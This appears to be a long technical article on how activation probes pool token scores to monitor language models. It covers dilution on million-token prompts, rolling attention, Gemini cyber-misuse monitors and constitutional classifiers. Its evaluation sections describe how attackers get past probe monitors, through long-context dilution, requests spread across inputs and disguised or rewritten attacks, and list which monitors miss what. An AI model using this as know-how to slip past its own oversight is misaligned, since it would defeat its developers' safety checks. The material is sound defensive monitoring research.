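The maximum is 5 with the ten tokens but would also be 5 with only one of them, so it is sensitive to stray scores. If one in a thousand ordinary tokens scores 5 by accident, about 63% of harmless texts of this length contain at least one such token and get the same score as the text in the example.

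A rolling mean is less sensitive to single tokens, but it is high only when the tokens carrying the evidence are close together. The best 40-token window has a mean of 0.5 if the ten tokens are adjacent, but −0.85 if they are spaced 100 tokens apart, because each window then contains at most one of them.

Softmax weighting gives a score between the mean and the maximum, approaching the mean as the temperature φ grows and the maximum as φ approaches zero. The best temperature depends on the scale of the scores, since multiplying every score by five has the same effect on the weights as dividing φ by five.

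For the attention result, suppose that q·x_t is 4 higher for the ten tokens than for the others. Each of the ten then has e⁴ (about 55) times the weight of an ordinary token. Together they have 36% of the weight, so the score is 0.36 × 5 − 0.64 × 1, or about 1.1. A single stray token with the same score and the same q·x_t would have 5% of the weight and raise the text's score only to −0.69. Attention pooling can therefore distinguish one such token from ten, unlike the maximum.

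### What the learned query adds

If the weights are fixed in advance, an attention probe is an ordinary linear probe on a weighted average of the activations:

Σ a_t (w·x_t + b) = w·(Σ a_t x_t) + b

Equal weights give the mean, and putting all the weight on the final token gives the last-token probe. With a learned query, the weights depend on the activations, so the pooled score is no longer a linear function of them. The probe still scores each token linearly, but the weight on each token's score varies from text to text.

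A query of zero gives every token the same weight, which is mean pooling. A query equal to w/φ gives softmax-weighted pooling. A separately trained query can also give weight to a token for reasons unrelated to that token's score. In one of McKenzie and colleagues' examples, the word "jammer" scored highest for high stakes, but the query put most of the weight on "research" and "purposes", and the probe classified the text as low-stakes. Softmax weighting would have given "jammer" the most weight.

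The gradient shows how a probe learns such a pattern. Let S be the pooled score of a text and y its label. One training step on that text changes q in proportion to

(y − σ(S)) Σ a_t (s_t − S) x_t

For a positive text, y − σ(S) is positive, so the query moves towards the activations of tokens that score above S and away from those that score below it. For a negative text, the query moves the opposite way. Training therefore gives more weight to tokens that reliably indicate the property and less to tokens that often score high in negative texts, if their activations differ enough for one query to separate them.

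This flexibility complicates training. Last-token and mean pooling keep the convex problem of the 2016 method, but an attention probe multiplies its attention weights by its token scores, so its loss can have several local minima and different random starting points can lead to different probes. Bajwa and Poesio, whose attention probe follows McKenzie and colleagues' design, trained it from three random seeds and averaged the scores. When they steered with it, they added only the averaged w to the model's activations, because the query affects how the probe combines tokens and does not represent the behaviour.

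Attention probes require negligible extra computation. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that an attention probe on Llama-3.3-70B needs about 16,000 operations per token, twice as many as a mean probe, while the model itself needs about 140 billion.

Kantamneni and colleagues introduced the attention probe in a 2025 paper mainly about sparse autoencoders. *Attention Probes*, a 2025 EleutherAI blog post by Shabalin and Belrose, extended the probe to several heads, each with its own query and scoring direction, whose outputs are added together. Each head also has a learned position bias m, so a token's weight is proportional to exp(q·x_t + mt). If m is very large, all the weight falls on the last token, so the last-token probe is a special case.

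A similar method for image models, called attentive probing, weights the patches of a picture. According to *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency*, a standard linear probe can understate what a model has learned if pretraining shaped its local features rather than a single representation of the whole image. Language models present a similar problem because they are pretrained to predict the next token at every position, not to form a single representation of the whole text.

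### High-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues wanted to detect conversations in which a model's answer or action could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical or investment advice. They prompted GPT-4o to write about 8,000 training texts of roughly 20 to 200 words, mostly in English but also in Hindi, German and French. Earlier attempts had produced texts whose labels could be guessed from particular words, so the researchers removed examples that a simple classifier based on word counts could label too easily.

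The probes read layer 31 of the 80 layers in Llama-3.3-70B. The test data came from six other sources:

| Test set | Subject | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | Harm to others | 2,984 |
| Aya Redteaming | Various | 1,513 |
| ToolACE | Various, with tool use | 734 |
| MT Samples | Medical | 604 |
| Mental Health | Harm to others, political | 540 |
| MTS Dialog | Medical | 86 |

GPT-4o also labelled these texts, and the researchers discarded those it rated as ambiguous. Half of the remaining examples in each set were high-stakes.

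Attention, softmax-weighted and mean pooling performed best. McKenzie and colleagues chose attention for their later experiments because it had the highest average AUROC on the development data, at more than 0.95. On the six test sets, it averaged 0.916, slightly below softmax-weighted pooling. The researchers describe attention's overall advantage over softmax-weighted and mean pooling as small. The last-token probe did poorly throughout. The maximum and the maximum of rolling means came close to the best probes on MTS Dialog but were less consistent elsewhere. MTS Dialog has only 86 examples, so it is weak evidence for either rule.

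McKenzie and colleagues explain the ranking by noting that high stakes often depend on the context of the whole conversation, which the three best rules take into account. The last token could carry that context too, so the last-token probe's poor result suggests that the model doesn't gather the relevant information there. The change of data may also have hurt this probe, because it depends on how a text ends, and short synthetic messages probably end differently from medical records or long dialogues.

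Mean pooling was best with small training sets, and attention and softmax pooling overtook it only with more examples. With a smaller model, Bajwa and Poesio also found mean pooling slightly better than attention for high-stakes conversations.

Attention pooling didn't solve the problem of misleading words. The probe rated a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but not when McKenzie and colleagues removed "emergency". Dilution also remained, since placing a dangerous request after a harmless one, such as planning a trip to Barcelona, could lower the score. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes texts, while the best language model the researchers prompted or fine-tuned for the same task caught 55%.

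### Predicting a reasoning model's answer

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found a much larger gain when they studied DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. In *Reasoning Theater*, they tested whether a probe could predict the model's final answer while the model was still reasoning. They used four-option multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of a broad knowledge test.

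They trained an attention probe at each layer on prefixes of random length, so that it could make a prediction at any point in the text. They then tested it at every position in the responses to 528 new questions and averaged its accuracy over positions and questions. The results at each probe's best layer were:

| Probe | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Attention probe | 87.98% |
| Linear probe | 31.85% |
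| Attention probe trained on random labels | 28.24% |

Chance was about 28%, so the linear probe had learned almost nothing. But it read only the current token, while the attention probe, halfway through a response, could use the question and all the reasoning so far. The probes therefore differ both in how many tokens they read and in whether they learn to weight them. A linear probe on the average activation of the same tokens would separate these effects, but Boppana and colleagues report no such probe. Their result shows that the answer is not readable in the same way at every token, but not how much of the 56-point gap comes from the learned weighting.

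The training settings also favoured the attention probe. Boppana and colleagues tried nine combinations of learning rate and weight decay for it and chose the one with the best test accuracy, which makes the 87.98% somewhat optimistic. They then used the same settings for the linear probe without tuning it separately. These choices are unlikely to explain most of the gap, since five of the nine settings gave the attention probe more than 75%. With the lowest learning rate, however, even the attention probe stayed at about 25%, so poor training settings can hide a usable signal.

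Boppana and colleagues included the random-label probe to check that the attention probe was reading the answer from the activations and not solving the questions itself. The check is weak because random labels contain no pattern that could carry over to new questions. Even a probe powerful enough to solve the questions would perform at chance after such training. The control mainly confirms that the evaluation doesn't leak the answers.

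The trained probe transferred to GPQA-Diamond, a set of harder science questions, where it predicted R1's answers with 67.77% accuracy without further training. Fine-tuning it on about 20 of those questions made practically no difference. Results on smaller models were less stable. For a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, attention probes at a few layers could predict the answer early in the reasoning, but probes at most layers failed. Boppana and colleagues suspect that training was unstable, a risk that a convex probe avoids.

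### When attention pooling does worse

Attention pooling performed worse than a plain average in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026), which studied probes that can move from one language model to another. A probe trained on one model normally fails on another because the same property has different coordinates in each. Bakker and Louizos replaced each activation with a list of its angles to the activations of several hundred shared example texts, called anchors. The probe then receives the same set of measurements from every model, whatever the size of the model's activations.

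In their safety test, six models answered prompts from two datasets, BeaverTails and Toxic-chat. A separate model, Llama Guard, labelled each answer safe or unsafe, and the probes had to predict the label from the answer's tokens. Each dataset had 600 training prompts, and unsafe answers were rare. On BeaverTails, five models answered 2.0% to 6.6% of the prompts unsafely, and the sixth answered 12.2% unsafely.

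Without class balancing, attention pooling had a much lower AUROC than mean pooling on both datasets, both on the probe's original model and on another. Giving the two classes equal total weight improved attention pooling substantially but did not close the gap. Stronger weight decay gave a further small gain. The balanced attention probe came close to mean pooling when transferred between models on BeaverTails, but it remained clearly worse on Toxic-chat and at a false positive rate of 10%.

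The gradient for the query suggests why balancing helps. Suppose that 12 of 600 training answers are unsafe and the probe gives every answer a 0.02 probability of being unsafe. The unsafe answers then have errors of 0.98, which add up to about 12, and the errors of the safe answers add up to the same amount in the other direction. With 300 answers in each class and a probability of 0.5, each total would be 150. Rare positives therefore make the gradient about 13 times weaker, so early stopping or weight decay can keep the query from learning to pick out the informative tokens. Class weights restore the gradient's strength, but the probe still has only 12 unsafe answers to learn from. Tyagi and Heimersheim's attention probes, which also had no class weights, often did better with balanced data too.

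Class imbalance can't be the whole explanation. When Bakker and Louizos used ordinary activations from the same datasets, attention pooling performed about as well as the mean. The failure was specific to attention on anchor-based features, and they did not identify its cause. Long answers were part of the problem on BeaverTails, where the balanced attention probe nearly matched the mean on short answers but fell well behind on long ones. On Toxic-chat, the gap was largest for medium-length answers.

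Even with ordinary activations, attention pooling is not a reliable improvement. Shabalin and Belrose at EleutherAI tested it on two small Gemma models and a range of text classification datasets. On the main collection, which included news topics, bank queries and jailbreak attempts, attention probes with eight heads mostly beat mean pooling, but single-head probes gave mixed results. The comparison also depended on the optimizer. They trained the attention probes with AdamW, a variant of the Adam optimizer, but found that mean probes did better with L-BFGS, which suits convex problems. Eight-head attention always beat mean probes trained with AdamW, but only mostly beat those trained with L-BFGS. A study that trains every probe with AdamW may therefore overstate the advantage of attention over mean pooling.

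### Matching the rule to the evidence

Mean pooling suits properties that show throughout a text, such as an academic tone. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) compared 19 pooling rules without a learned query on 17 concepts, using the same passages and layers for every rule. Most passages were 300 to 500 tokens long. Averaged over three models, the best rule, a hierarchical one based on windows of tokens, reached an AUROC of 0.780, compared with 0.764 for the last token. This closes only 7% of the gap between the last token's score and a perfect AUROC. The plain mean was also among the leading rules.

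On some concepts, the rules differed by more than they did on average. For six concepts, including academic tone and computer code, every rule scored above 0.90, while scores for several others, such as hedging, were close to chance. On six concepts of medium difficulty, including toxicity and film-review sentiment, the hierarchical rule beat the last token by 0.042 to 0.113. The benchmark may put the last token at some disadvantage because it cuts long texts to a fixed range of lengths. The final token can then fall in the middle of an argument, where nothing in particular would lead the model to summarize the earlier text.

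The last token works better when the model has to compute the answer to the relevant question at the end of the text. Bajwa and Poesio's sycophancy data are one example, since the replies usually differed only in the last word or so. EleutherAI found that the better choice depended on the task. Mean pooling generally beat the last token on its main collection of datasets, but the last token did better on datasets from *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. Attention pooling was not clearly better than the last token on those datasets. Its position bias allows it to reproduce last-token pooling, but training did not necessarily find that solution.

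When the position of the evidence is known, a probe can average over only those tokens, but this is not always better than reading the last token alone. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) tested this with difference-of-means probes on two large models. On one dataset, averaging over the tokens of the question, or over the last five or ten tokens, was often as good as reading the last token and sometimes slightly better. On the other dataset, these averages were less stable and often worse. A model may represent a property most clearly at tokens other than the ones that express it, since it can recognize a rhetorical question only after reading what follows.

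Attention or softmax weighting suits cases where the evidence is in a few tokens whose position varies, if there are enough labelled examples of both classes. Taking the maximum needs no extra parameters and makes sense if a single token can justify the label, but the probe must rarely give false alarms on individual tokens. A rolling mean is a compromise for evidence that fills a sentence or a short passage.

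Some studies use "max pooling" for a different operation. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) takes the largest value of each activation coordinate over all tokens, then applies the probe to detect environmental, social and governance topics. Suppose two tokens have activations (3, 0) and (0, 3), and w is (1, −1). The token scores are 3 and −3, so their maximum is 3. Taking the maximum of each coordinate first gives (3, 3), which matches neither token and scores 0. Pooling by coordinate did best on the social and governance tasks, while using the last token did best on the easier environmental task. These results support looking for strong local signals in the harder tasks, but they don't show that the maximum of the token scores would have done equally well.

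A probe should use the same pooling rule in training and deployment. Sadeghi and Becker computed directions at the last token and used them to score every token. Taking the maximum of those scores was worse in every case than using the last token's score alone. Averaging them raised AUROC for sentiment by 0.006 to 0.015, but the gains were not statistically significant. The class means and the variation within each class can differ between the last token and the rest of the text, so a direction that separates the classes at the last token may separate them poorly elsewhere. They did not compute directions from all token positions, so their result is not evidence against training a probe with the maximum from the start.

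## Long inputs and monitoring as text is generated

A probe trained on short texts may have to monitor very long ones. McKenzie and colleagues' training texts had at most about 200 words, while Google's Gemini models accept prompts of about a million tokens. A monitor may also have to judge an answer while the model is still writing it, to stop a harmful answer partway through. Pooling rules have faults that hardly matter on short, complete texts but show up in both of these tasks.

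### Dilution and accumulated false alarms

In the earlier 1,000-token example, ten relevant tokens score 5 and the others −1. Each relevant token has e⁴ (about 55) times the attention weight of an ordinary one, which gives the ten 36% of the total weight and the text a score of 1.1. If the text grows to 100,000 tokens, their share of the weight falls to

10e⁴ / (10e⁴ + 99,990) ≈ 0.5%

and the score sinks to about −0.97. A text with no relevant tokens scores −1, so almost nothing separates the two. The plain mean is even closer, at −0.9994.

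For the relevant tokens to keep a 36% share at 100,000 tokens, the query would have to score them 8.6 above the others instead of 4. The required gap grows with the logarithm of the length, by ln 100 (about 4.6) for every hundredfold increase. A gap of 4 is already enough to classify the short text correctly, so training on short texts does little to widen it.

Taking the maximum has the opposite fault. Suppose one ordinary token in 100,000 scores above the threshold by accident. If these accidents are independent, the chance of at least one in a text of N tokens is

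1 − (1 − 0.00001)^N

If each token independently has a one in 100,000 chance of triggering a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a text is about 1% for 1,000 tokens, 63% for 100,000 and 99.995% for a million. Keeping that chance at 1% for million-token texts would require a per-token rate of about one in 100 million. Real false alarms cluster because neighbouring tokens share a context, so the chance probably rises more slowly with length than in this calculation. It still rises, so a threshold chosen on short texts will trigger false alarms on a larger share of long ones.

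### Moving averages and sliding windows

In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, proposed a repair that leaves training unchanged. They train a linear probe on the mean activation of each text. To score a new text, they convert each token's score into a probability p_t and update a running average, called an exponential moving average:

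E_t = αp_t + (1 − α)E_{t−1}

The average E_t starts at zero, α is 0.5, and the text's score is the largest value E_t reaches. The newest token has half the weight, the one before it a quarter, and so on. If ordinary tokens have a probability near 0 and harmful ones near 1, one stray token raises the average to 0.5, two in a row to 0.75 and four to 0.94. A threshold of 0.9 therefore requires four such tokens in a row, however long the text is.

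They tested this on prompts seeking information about biological weapons and compared the probes with separate classifiers built from smaller language models. The mean probe did worse than the smallest classifier, which used 0.6% as much compute as the monitored model. The exponential average probe did better than a classifier that used 2%, but worse than one that used 9%. Both probes were trained the same way, so the improvement came from how they combined the token scores at test time. Attackers wrote some of the test prompts to defeat other classifiers, and nobody attacked the probes directly.

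Cunningham and colleagues also tried ending the prompt with a question about whether it contained harmful biological information, then applying the probe only to the last token. This worked about as well as the exponential average but required the model to process the extra words. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) found that a suffix asking for a classification consistently improved detection of malicious inputs on benchmarks not used in training. Even a suffix with a meaningless criterion improved the ranking of malicious inputs above benign ones, while naming the real criterion helped at low false positive rates. Those tests used single-turn chat prompts, so they don't show whether a suffix can gather evidence from a million tokens.

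At Google DeepMind, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, developed two other pooling rules for long prompts. Both first pass each activation through a small two-layer network, which produces a shorter vector y_t, and both use several heads. The first rule, MultiMax, takes the largest token score in each head and adds up the results:

Σ_h max_t (v_h·y_t)

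Adding harmless text can't lower this sum, so it can't dilute the evidence. But it can raise the sum, and each additional head adds another chance of a false alarm.

The other rule, rolling attention, computes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten consecutive tokens and then takes the largest of these averages. For one head, the average for the window ending at token t is

A_t = (a_{t−9}v_{t−9} + … + a_tv_t) / (a_{t−9} + … + a_t)

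where v_j is the score of token j and a_j = exp(q·y_j) is its unnormalized weight. A relevant token now competes with at most nine ordinary ones, regardless of the length of the text.

The rules respond differently to stray tokens. In the 100,000-token example, with a stray token defined as a single token that scores 5 by accident, they give:

| Pooling rule | Ten relevant tokens in a row | One stray token, favoured by the query | One stray token, not favoured |
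|---|---|---|---|
| Attention over the whole text | −0.97 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Exponential average of scores, then maximum | 4.99 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Maximum | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Attention in ten-token windows, then maximum | 5 | 4.2 | −0.4 |

Rolling attention suppresses a stray token only if the query gives it little weight, so a false alarm requires two errors at the same token. Unlike a plain rolling mean, it can also detect relevant tokens that are far apart, because a token with a high weight largely determines its window's score.

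All of these rules can run while a model generates text. Attention over the whole text might seem to require recalculating every weight at each new token, but Kramár and colleagues show that an update is enough:

A_new = A_old + β(v − A_old)

Here v is the score of the new token and β is its share of all the weight so far. The monitor needs to store only two numbers per head, the current average and the logarithm of the total weight. Because of dilution, after 100,000 ordinary tokens, a new token with 55 times the usual weight moves the average only 0.05% of the way to its own score, while the exponential average moves halfway with every new token. Rolling attention needs a little more memory, for the last ten tokens' scores and weights and the highest average so far.

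### The Gemini cyber-misuse test

Kramár and colleagues tested these rules on requests for help with cyberattacks, using activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Such requests are hard to detect because they resemble questions from people who defend computer systems, and both resemble ordinary coding questions. The monitor reads the prompt but not the model's answer.

The training mixture contained 3,175 prompts, none of them long, including 41 multi-turn attacks. The researchers chose each probe's threshold using other ordinary short prompts and short attacks. They then tested the probes under nine conditions, four with harmless prompts and five with attacks. The long test prompts combined a request with code repositories and averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the long attacks, the harmful request came at the beginning, at the end or just before the last repository. Two conditions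 used attempts to disguise short attacks, one with publicly known methods and the other with rewrites by another Gemini model.

The error rates were:

| Test condition | Mean linear | Attention | Rolling attention | Automated search | Attention trained on long inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *False alarms* | | | | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 1.05% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Harmless short security questions | 11.41% | 10.07% | 6.71% | 5.37% | 7.04% |
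| Harmless multi-turn security discussions | 8.20% | 3.28% | 11.48% | 6.56% | 4.92% |
| Ordinary long prompts | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.23% | 1.72% | 1.17% |
| *Missed attacks* | | | | | |
| Short attacks | 13.69% | 9.98% | 8.58% | 9.74% | 9.40% |
| Long attacks | 99.13% | 87.88% | 3.03% | 4.76% | 1.34% |
| Multi-turn attacks | 63.32% | 35.91% | 26.25% | 32.05% | 29.34% |
| Known disguises | 70.48% | 2.40% | 2.41% | 11.28% | 3.33% |
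| Model-written disguises | 47.56% | 43.39% | 42.46% | 27.61% | 35.50% |
| **Weighted error** | **6.18%** | **3.53%** | **2.64%** | **2.53%** | **2.38%** |

The mean linear probe missed nearly every long attack, while rolling attention missed only 3.03% of them, a 97% reduction in misses. On short attacks, rolling attention reduced the miss rate by 37%, from 13.69% to 8.58%.

The gain over ordinary attention is even more confined to long prompts. The conditions other than the two with long prompts add almost the same total to the weighted error for attention and rolling attention. Ordinary attention flagged none of the ordinary long prompts and missed 88% of the long attacks, as we would expect from the dilution calculation. This contradicts one passage in the paper, which attributes excessive false alarms on long contexts to ordinary attention.

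The exponential average overcorrected. It reduced the linear probe's misses on long attacks from 99.13% to 1.73% but raised false alarms on ordinary long prompts from 0.5% to 13.55%. It also flagged 75% of the harmless multi-turn discussions, and its weighted error was 8.63%, worse than the mean's. With α at 0.5, a few consecutive high scores among 900,000 tokens are enough to trigger it. MultiMax had a weighted error of 5.35%, with false alarms on 7.76% of ordinary long prompts. Doubling the number of heads to 20 raised this false alarm rate to 82%.

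The weighted error depends heavily on how much a missed attack counts. The stated weights are 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions and discussions, but the individual error rates reproduce the published totals only if missed attacks have a weight of 2. With the stated weight of 5, the mean linear probe's total would be about 12% and rolling attention's just over 4%, although the five probes in the table would rank in the same order.

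The researchers also report totals with the weight on missed attacks cut to one fifth of their chosen value and the thresholds reset to match. Ordinary attention scored 0.94% and rolling attention 0.88%. These totals are almost equal, even though ordinary attention missed 92% of the long attacks and rolling attention missed 10%. The miss rate on long attacks is therefore worth checking separately for anyone who expects attackers to use long prompts.

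No probe in this test was reliable against every kind of attack. Rolling attention missed 26% of multi-turn attacks and 42% of the model-written disguises. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor. The results on long attacks may understate the problem, since each attack contained its harmful request in one place. In separate tests at Anthropic, Cunningham and colleagues found that some attackers evaded an earlier monitor by spreading a request over a long input. A ten-token window could still catch these attacks if the model combines the parts in its activations, but the Gemini experiment did not test this.

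### Long training data and automated search

The attention probe had the lowest weighted error of the five, 2.38%, when its training data included long prompts. It missed only 1.34% of the long attacks, so ordinary attention can handle long inputs if it is trained on them. Long training texts may lead the probe to learn the larger gap in query values that short texts do not require.

Training on long prompts took 22 times the resources of training on short ones. For a model with 4,096 numbers per activation, a single million-token prompt produces about 8 gigabytes of activations at one layer, at two bytes per number. Kramár and colleagues could not fit their long training set into their accelerators' memory, so they had to keep moving data in and out. Without any long training data, rolling attention came within 0.26 percentage points of the weighted error achieved by training on long prompts.

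The researchers also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly modifies a program and keeps the versions that score well. It started from an attention probe and tried about 2,500 architectures. It produced MultiMax with learned weights for the heads early on, although the starting program contained no maximum. The final version applies a learned gate to each feature and takes its maximum and minimum over the text. It also has an L1 penalty and a penalty that discourages features from duplicating one another.

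The search produced a probe with a weighted error of 2.53%, slightly lower than rolling attention's. However, the search's scoring data included some long prompts, so it could favour architectures that handled them well, even though the probes' weights were trained only on short prompts. According to Kramár and colleagues, the large early improvement in the search's learning curve probably reflected lucky random seeds, and the resulting architectures improved less on the test data than the curve suggested.

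### Seeds, error bars and the linear baseline

The researchers trained each main architecture from 100 random starting points, or seeds, and kept the probe with the lowest validation error. Compared with using the seed with the median validation error, this lowered the weighted test error by an average of 0.8 percentage points across architectures, though the median reduction was only 0.3 points. Choosing a better architecture lowered the error more, from 6.4% for the mean linear probe to 2.5% or 2.7% for the best architecture, both at the median seed (the paper gives different figures for the best architecture). Selecting seeds helped most for MultiMax variants, whose results varied widely, and slightly hurt the exponential average.

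The researchers calculated error bars for the probes by simulating repeats of the whole procedure of training a probe with 100 seeds and choosing one. Rolling attention beat both linear probes in every simulation and ordinary attention in more than 99.6% of them. It beat the automated search in 51%, so the data don't show which of those two is better.

These simulations account for luck in selecting seeds but not in choosing test prompts, and some test sets were small. There were 812 ordinary long prompts, and each false alarm on one of them adds about 0.05 points to the weighted error, so the 0.11-point difference between rolling attention and the automated search amounts to about two prompts. The large differences on long attacks are much less likely to be due to the choice of test prompts.

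A more serious problem is that the linear baseline was weak. All the probes used AdamW with a learning rate of 0.0001 for 1,000 steps. AdamW changes each weight by roughly the learning rate per step, so a weight could move by only about 0.1 in total. On a set of public classification tasks, a linear probe trained this way had a median AUROC of 0.81, against 0.94 for ordinary logistic regression. Kramár and colleagues attribute the difference to settings tuned for probes with at least 10 to 100 times as many parameters.

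The variation between seeds is further evidence of incomplete training. With a penalty, fully trained linear probes should be nearly identical whatever their starting weights. But with the exponential average, the linear probe's weighted error was 8.4% at the median seed and 4.7% at the seed that did best on the test data. Small differences in the weights may have a large effect when the final score is a maximum over a million tokens, but thorough training should have removed most of those differences.

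Better tuning would not have made the mean work on long prompts. No choice of w prevents 900,000 tokens of code from diluting one short request, and the exponential average caught almost all the long attacks with a linear probe trained in the same way. But better tuning could have narrowed the gap on short attacks, where the linear probe missed 13.69% and rolling attention missed 8.58%. The small network in front of the attention heads may also explain that gap. Applying rolling attention to the scores of a well-tuned linear probe, without the network, could separate these explanations.

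Kramár and colleagues conclude that there is "significant headroom in probe performance". The results support this if the starting point is a probe trained on short prompts with ordinary attention or a mean. The case for large further gains is weaker. Rolling attention and the automated search reached about the same error by different routes. Some individual seeds scored as low as 1.7% on the test data, but choosing the best of 100 on the test set exaggerates what a developer could achieve. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify the same requests, had an error of 2.04%. It missed 14% of the multi-turn attacks and 21% of the model-written disguises, so better detection of those attacks is possible, though perhaps not from activations at one layer. (One sentence in the paper claims that a variant of rolling attention outperformed all the language models tested, but its error was 2.50%.)

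### Training a probe to judge unfinished text

A monitor that can interrupt an answer has to make a prediction at every token, but its training labels usually describe the whole exchange. Suppose two conversations begin with the same harmless passage, and only one later becomes harmful. If the probe is trained to predict the final label at every token, the shared passage is labelled harmful in one conversation and harmless in the other. Cross-entropy loss then pushes the probe's prediction on that passage towards 50%, even though nothing harmful has happened yet.

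Cunningham and colleagues changed the training loss in *Constitutional Classifiers++* to address this. They first average the linear probe's scores over the most recent 16 tokens, a step they call logit smoothing. Write m_t for this average at token t, y for the label of the exchange and ℓ for the cross-entropy. The loss for one exchange is

Σ_t w_t ℓ(y, σ(m_t)), with w_t proportional to exp(m_t/τ)

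The weights add up to 1, and the temperature τ is 1. Positions with high scores therefore dominate the loss, while those with clearly negative scores contribute little to it.

If a harmful exchange has 90 positions with a smoothed score of −4 and ten with a score of 3, the loss with equal weights is 3.62, because the 90 low scores count as errors. With softmax weights, those 90 positions get less than 1% of the total weight and the loss is 0.08. The probe can therefore give low scores to the harmless parts of a harmful exchange without a large penalty.

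In a harmless exchange, the same weighting heavily penalizes false alarms. If 99 positions score −4 and one scores 3, the loss is 0.05 with equal weights. With softmax weights, the one high score gets 92% of the weight and the loss is 2.80. This matches how the monitor is used, since a single flag is enough to stop the answer. Weighting each position by the size of its score, whether positive or negative, would not give the false alarm this extra weight. In a harmful exchange, it would also emphasize confident predictions of harmlessness before the harmful passage and penalize them as errors.

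The softmax here weights the losses, not the scores as in softmax-weighted pooling, so the monitor still produces a separate score at every token. The probe remains linear, but the loss is no longer convex because the weights depend on the probe's scores. During monitoring, an exponential average replaces the 16-token average because it requires storing only one number between tokens.

Cunningham and colleagues trained probes without smoothing, without softmax weights, and without either. They tested them with the same attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 and the same refusal rate as in the layer-count experiment. Adding either one reduced the number of harmful answers that got through, and using both reduced it most. Smoothing over about 16 tokens worked better than no smoothing or much longer windows.

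They also compared the softmax loss with one that uses the highest probability reached so far at each token. This resembles how a monitor stops an answer, but only the highest-scoring position then affects the weight updates, which can make the probe hard to train. A version that introduced this maximum gradually was also worse than the softmax loss. These tests cut off conversations at 20,000 tokens, so they do not show whether the method would control false alarms over a million tokens.

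A detector can also monitor text as it is generated without special training. *LLM Safety From Within* (2026) takes a detector trained to classify complete texts and applies it, unchanged, to longer and longer prefixes of an answer. This can work only if the activations of unfinished text are similar enough to those of finished text. The paper also suggests using a higher threshold while a model is reasoning, because the model may repeat a user's sensitive question before giving a harmless answer.

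### Computing costs and deployed monitors

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a linear probe on all layers of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, assuming 46 layers of 4,096 numbers each. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. The probe also adds little delay because it can run alongside the model. In *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), probes with 12.6 million parameters took less than a millisecond, while the 8-billion-parameter model they monitored typically took 50 to 500 milliseconds to generate its output.

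Probes take so little compute that they are useful as a first filter. A probe can screen all traffic and pass uncertain cases to a language model, which then reads only a small share of the conversations. In the Gemini experiment, the best combination of rolling attention and Gemini 2.5 Flash sent about 8% of prompts to Flash and had a lower error than either alone, although the error bars overlapped. The findings also informed the deployment of probes in user-facing versions of Gemini.

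Anthropic's system works in a similar way. Its linear probe sends about 5.5% of conversations to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, and the final score combines the outputs of both. Cunningham and colleagues tested it on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025 as a shadow deployment, a trial in which a system's decisions do not affect users. It flagged 0.05% of queries, which *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes as an 87% drop from the original system. The paper also reports that the system adds about 1% to the computation needed for Claude Opus 4 traffic.

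The reduction in refusals is not clearly due to the probe. The 87% figure is based on the original system's published refusal rate of 0.38%, but in the researchers' later comparison, their implementation of that system refused only 0.073%. A two-stage system without a probe refused 0.036%, less than the system with one. The clearest benefit of adding the probe is that it reduced computation about eightfold compared with that two-stage system. Attackers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on the system with the probe and five in 569,000 on the one without. At the rate for the system without the probe, we would expect between one and two in 198,000 attempts, so these numbers are too small to show that the probe made the system more secure.

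Other developers have since adopted similar monitors. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI reported that it had added activation classifiers for cyber abuse to GPT-5.6's safeguards. According to NeuralTrust, which sells AI security products, Claude Opus 5's cyber safeguards also screen all traffic with a probe and send suspicious conversations to a language-model classifier.

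## Small nonlinear probes

The Gemini attention probes pass each activation through a small network before scoring it, so even their scores for single tokens are not linear. Alain and Bengio had avoided hidden layers to keep training convex. A hidden layer lets a probe detect combinations of features that no single direction captures, but it makes the probe somewhat less useful for diagnosis.

### What a linear probe cannot read

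Suppose a user asks an assistant whether its previous answer was accurate, and we want to know whether the reply is a lie. Let the first coordinate of the activation be 1 if the previous answer was accurate and −1 if not. Let the second be 1 if the reply is "Yes" and −1 if "No".

| Previous answer | Reply | Activation | Lie? | Product of coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Yes | (1, 1) | No | 1 |
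| Accurate | No | (1, −1) | Yes | −1 |
| Inaccurate | Yes | (−1, 1) | Yes | −1 |
| Inaccurate | No | (−1, −1) | No | 1 |

The reply is a lie exactly when the two coordinates differ, a relation called exclusive-or. Both classes have a mean of (0, 0), so the difference of means is zero and gives no direction. Logistic regression can't find one either. With weights (w₁, w₂), and ignoring the constant, the lies score w₁ − w₂ and w₂ − w₁, while the truthful replies score w₁ + w₂ and −w₁ − w₂. Both pairs are symmetric around zero, so no threshold separates the classes, and the AUROC is 0.5 whatever the weights.

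Adding one term, the product x₁x₂, solves the problem. So do two hidden units, because

ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) = |x₁ + x₂|

which is 2 for the truthful replies and 0 for the lies.

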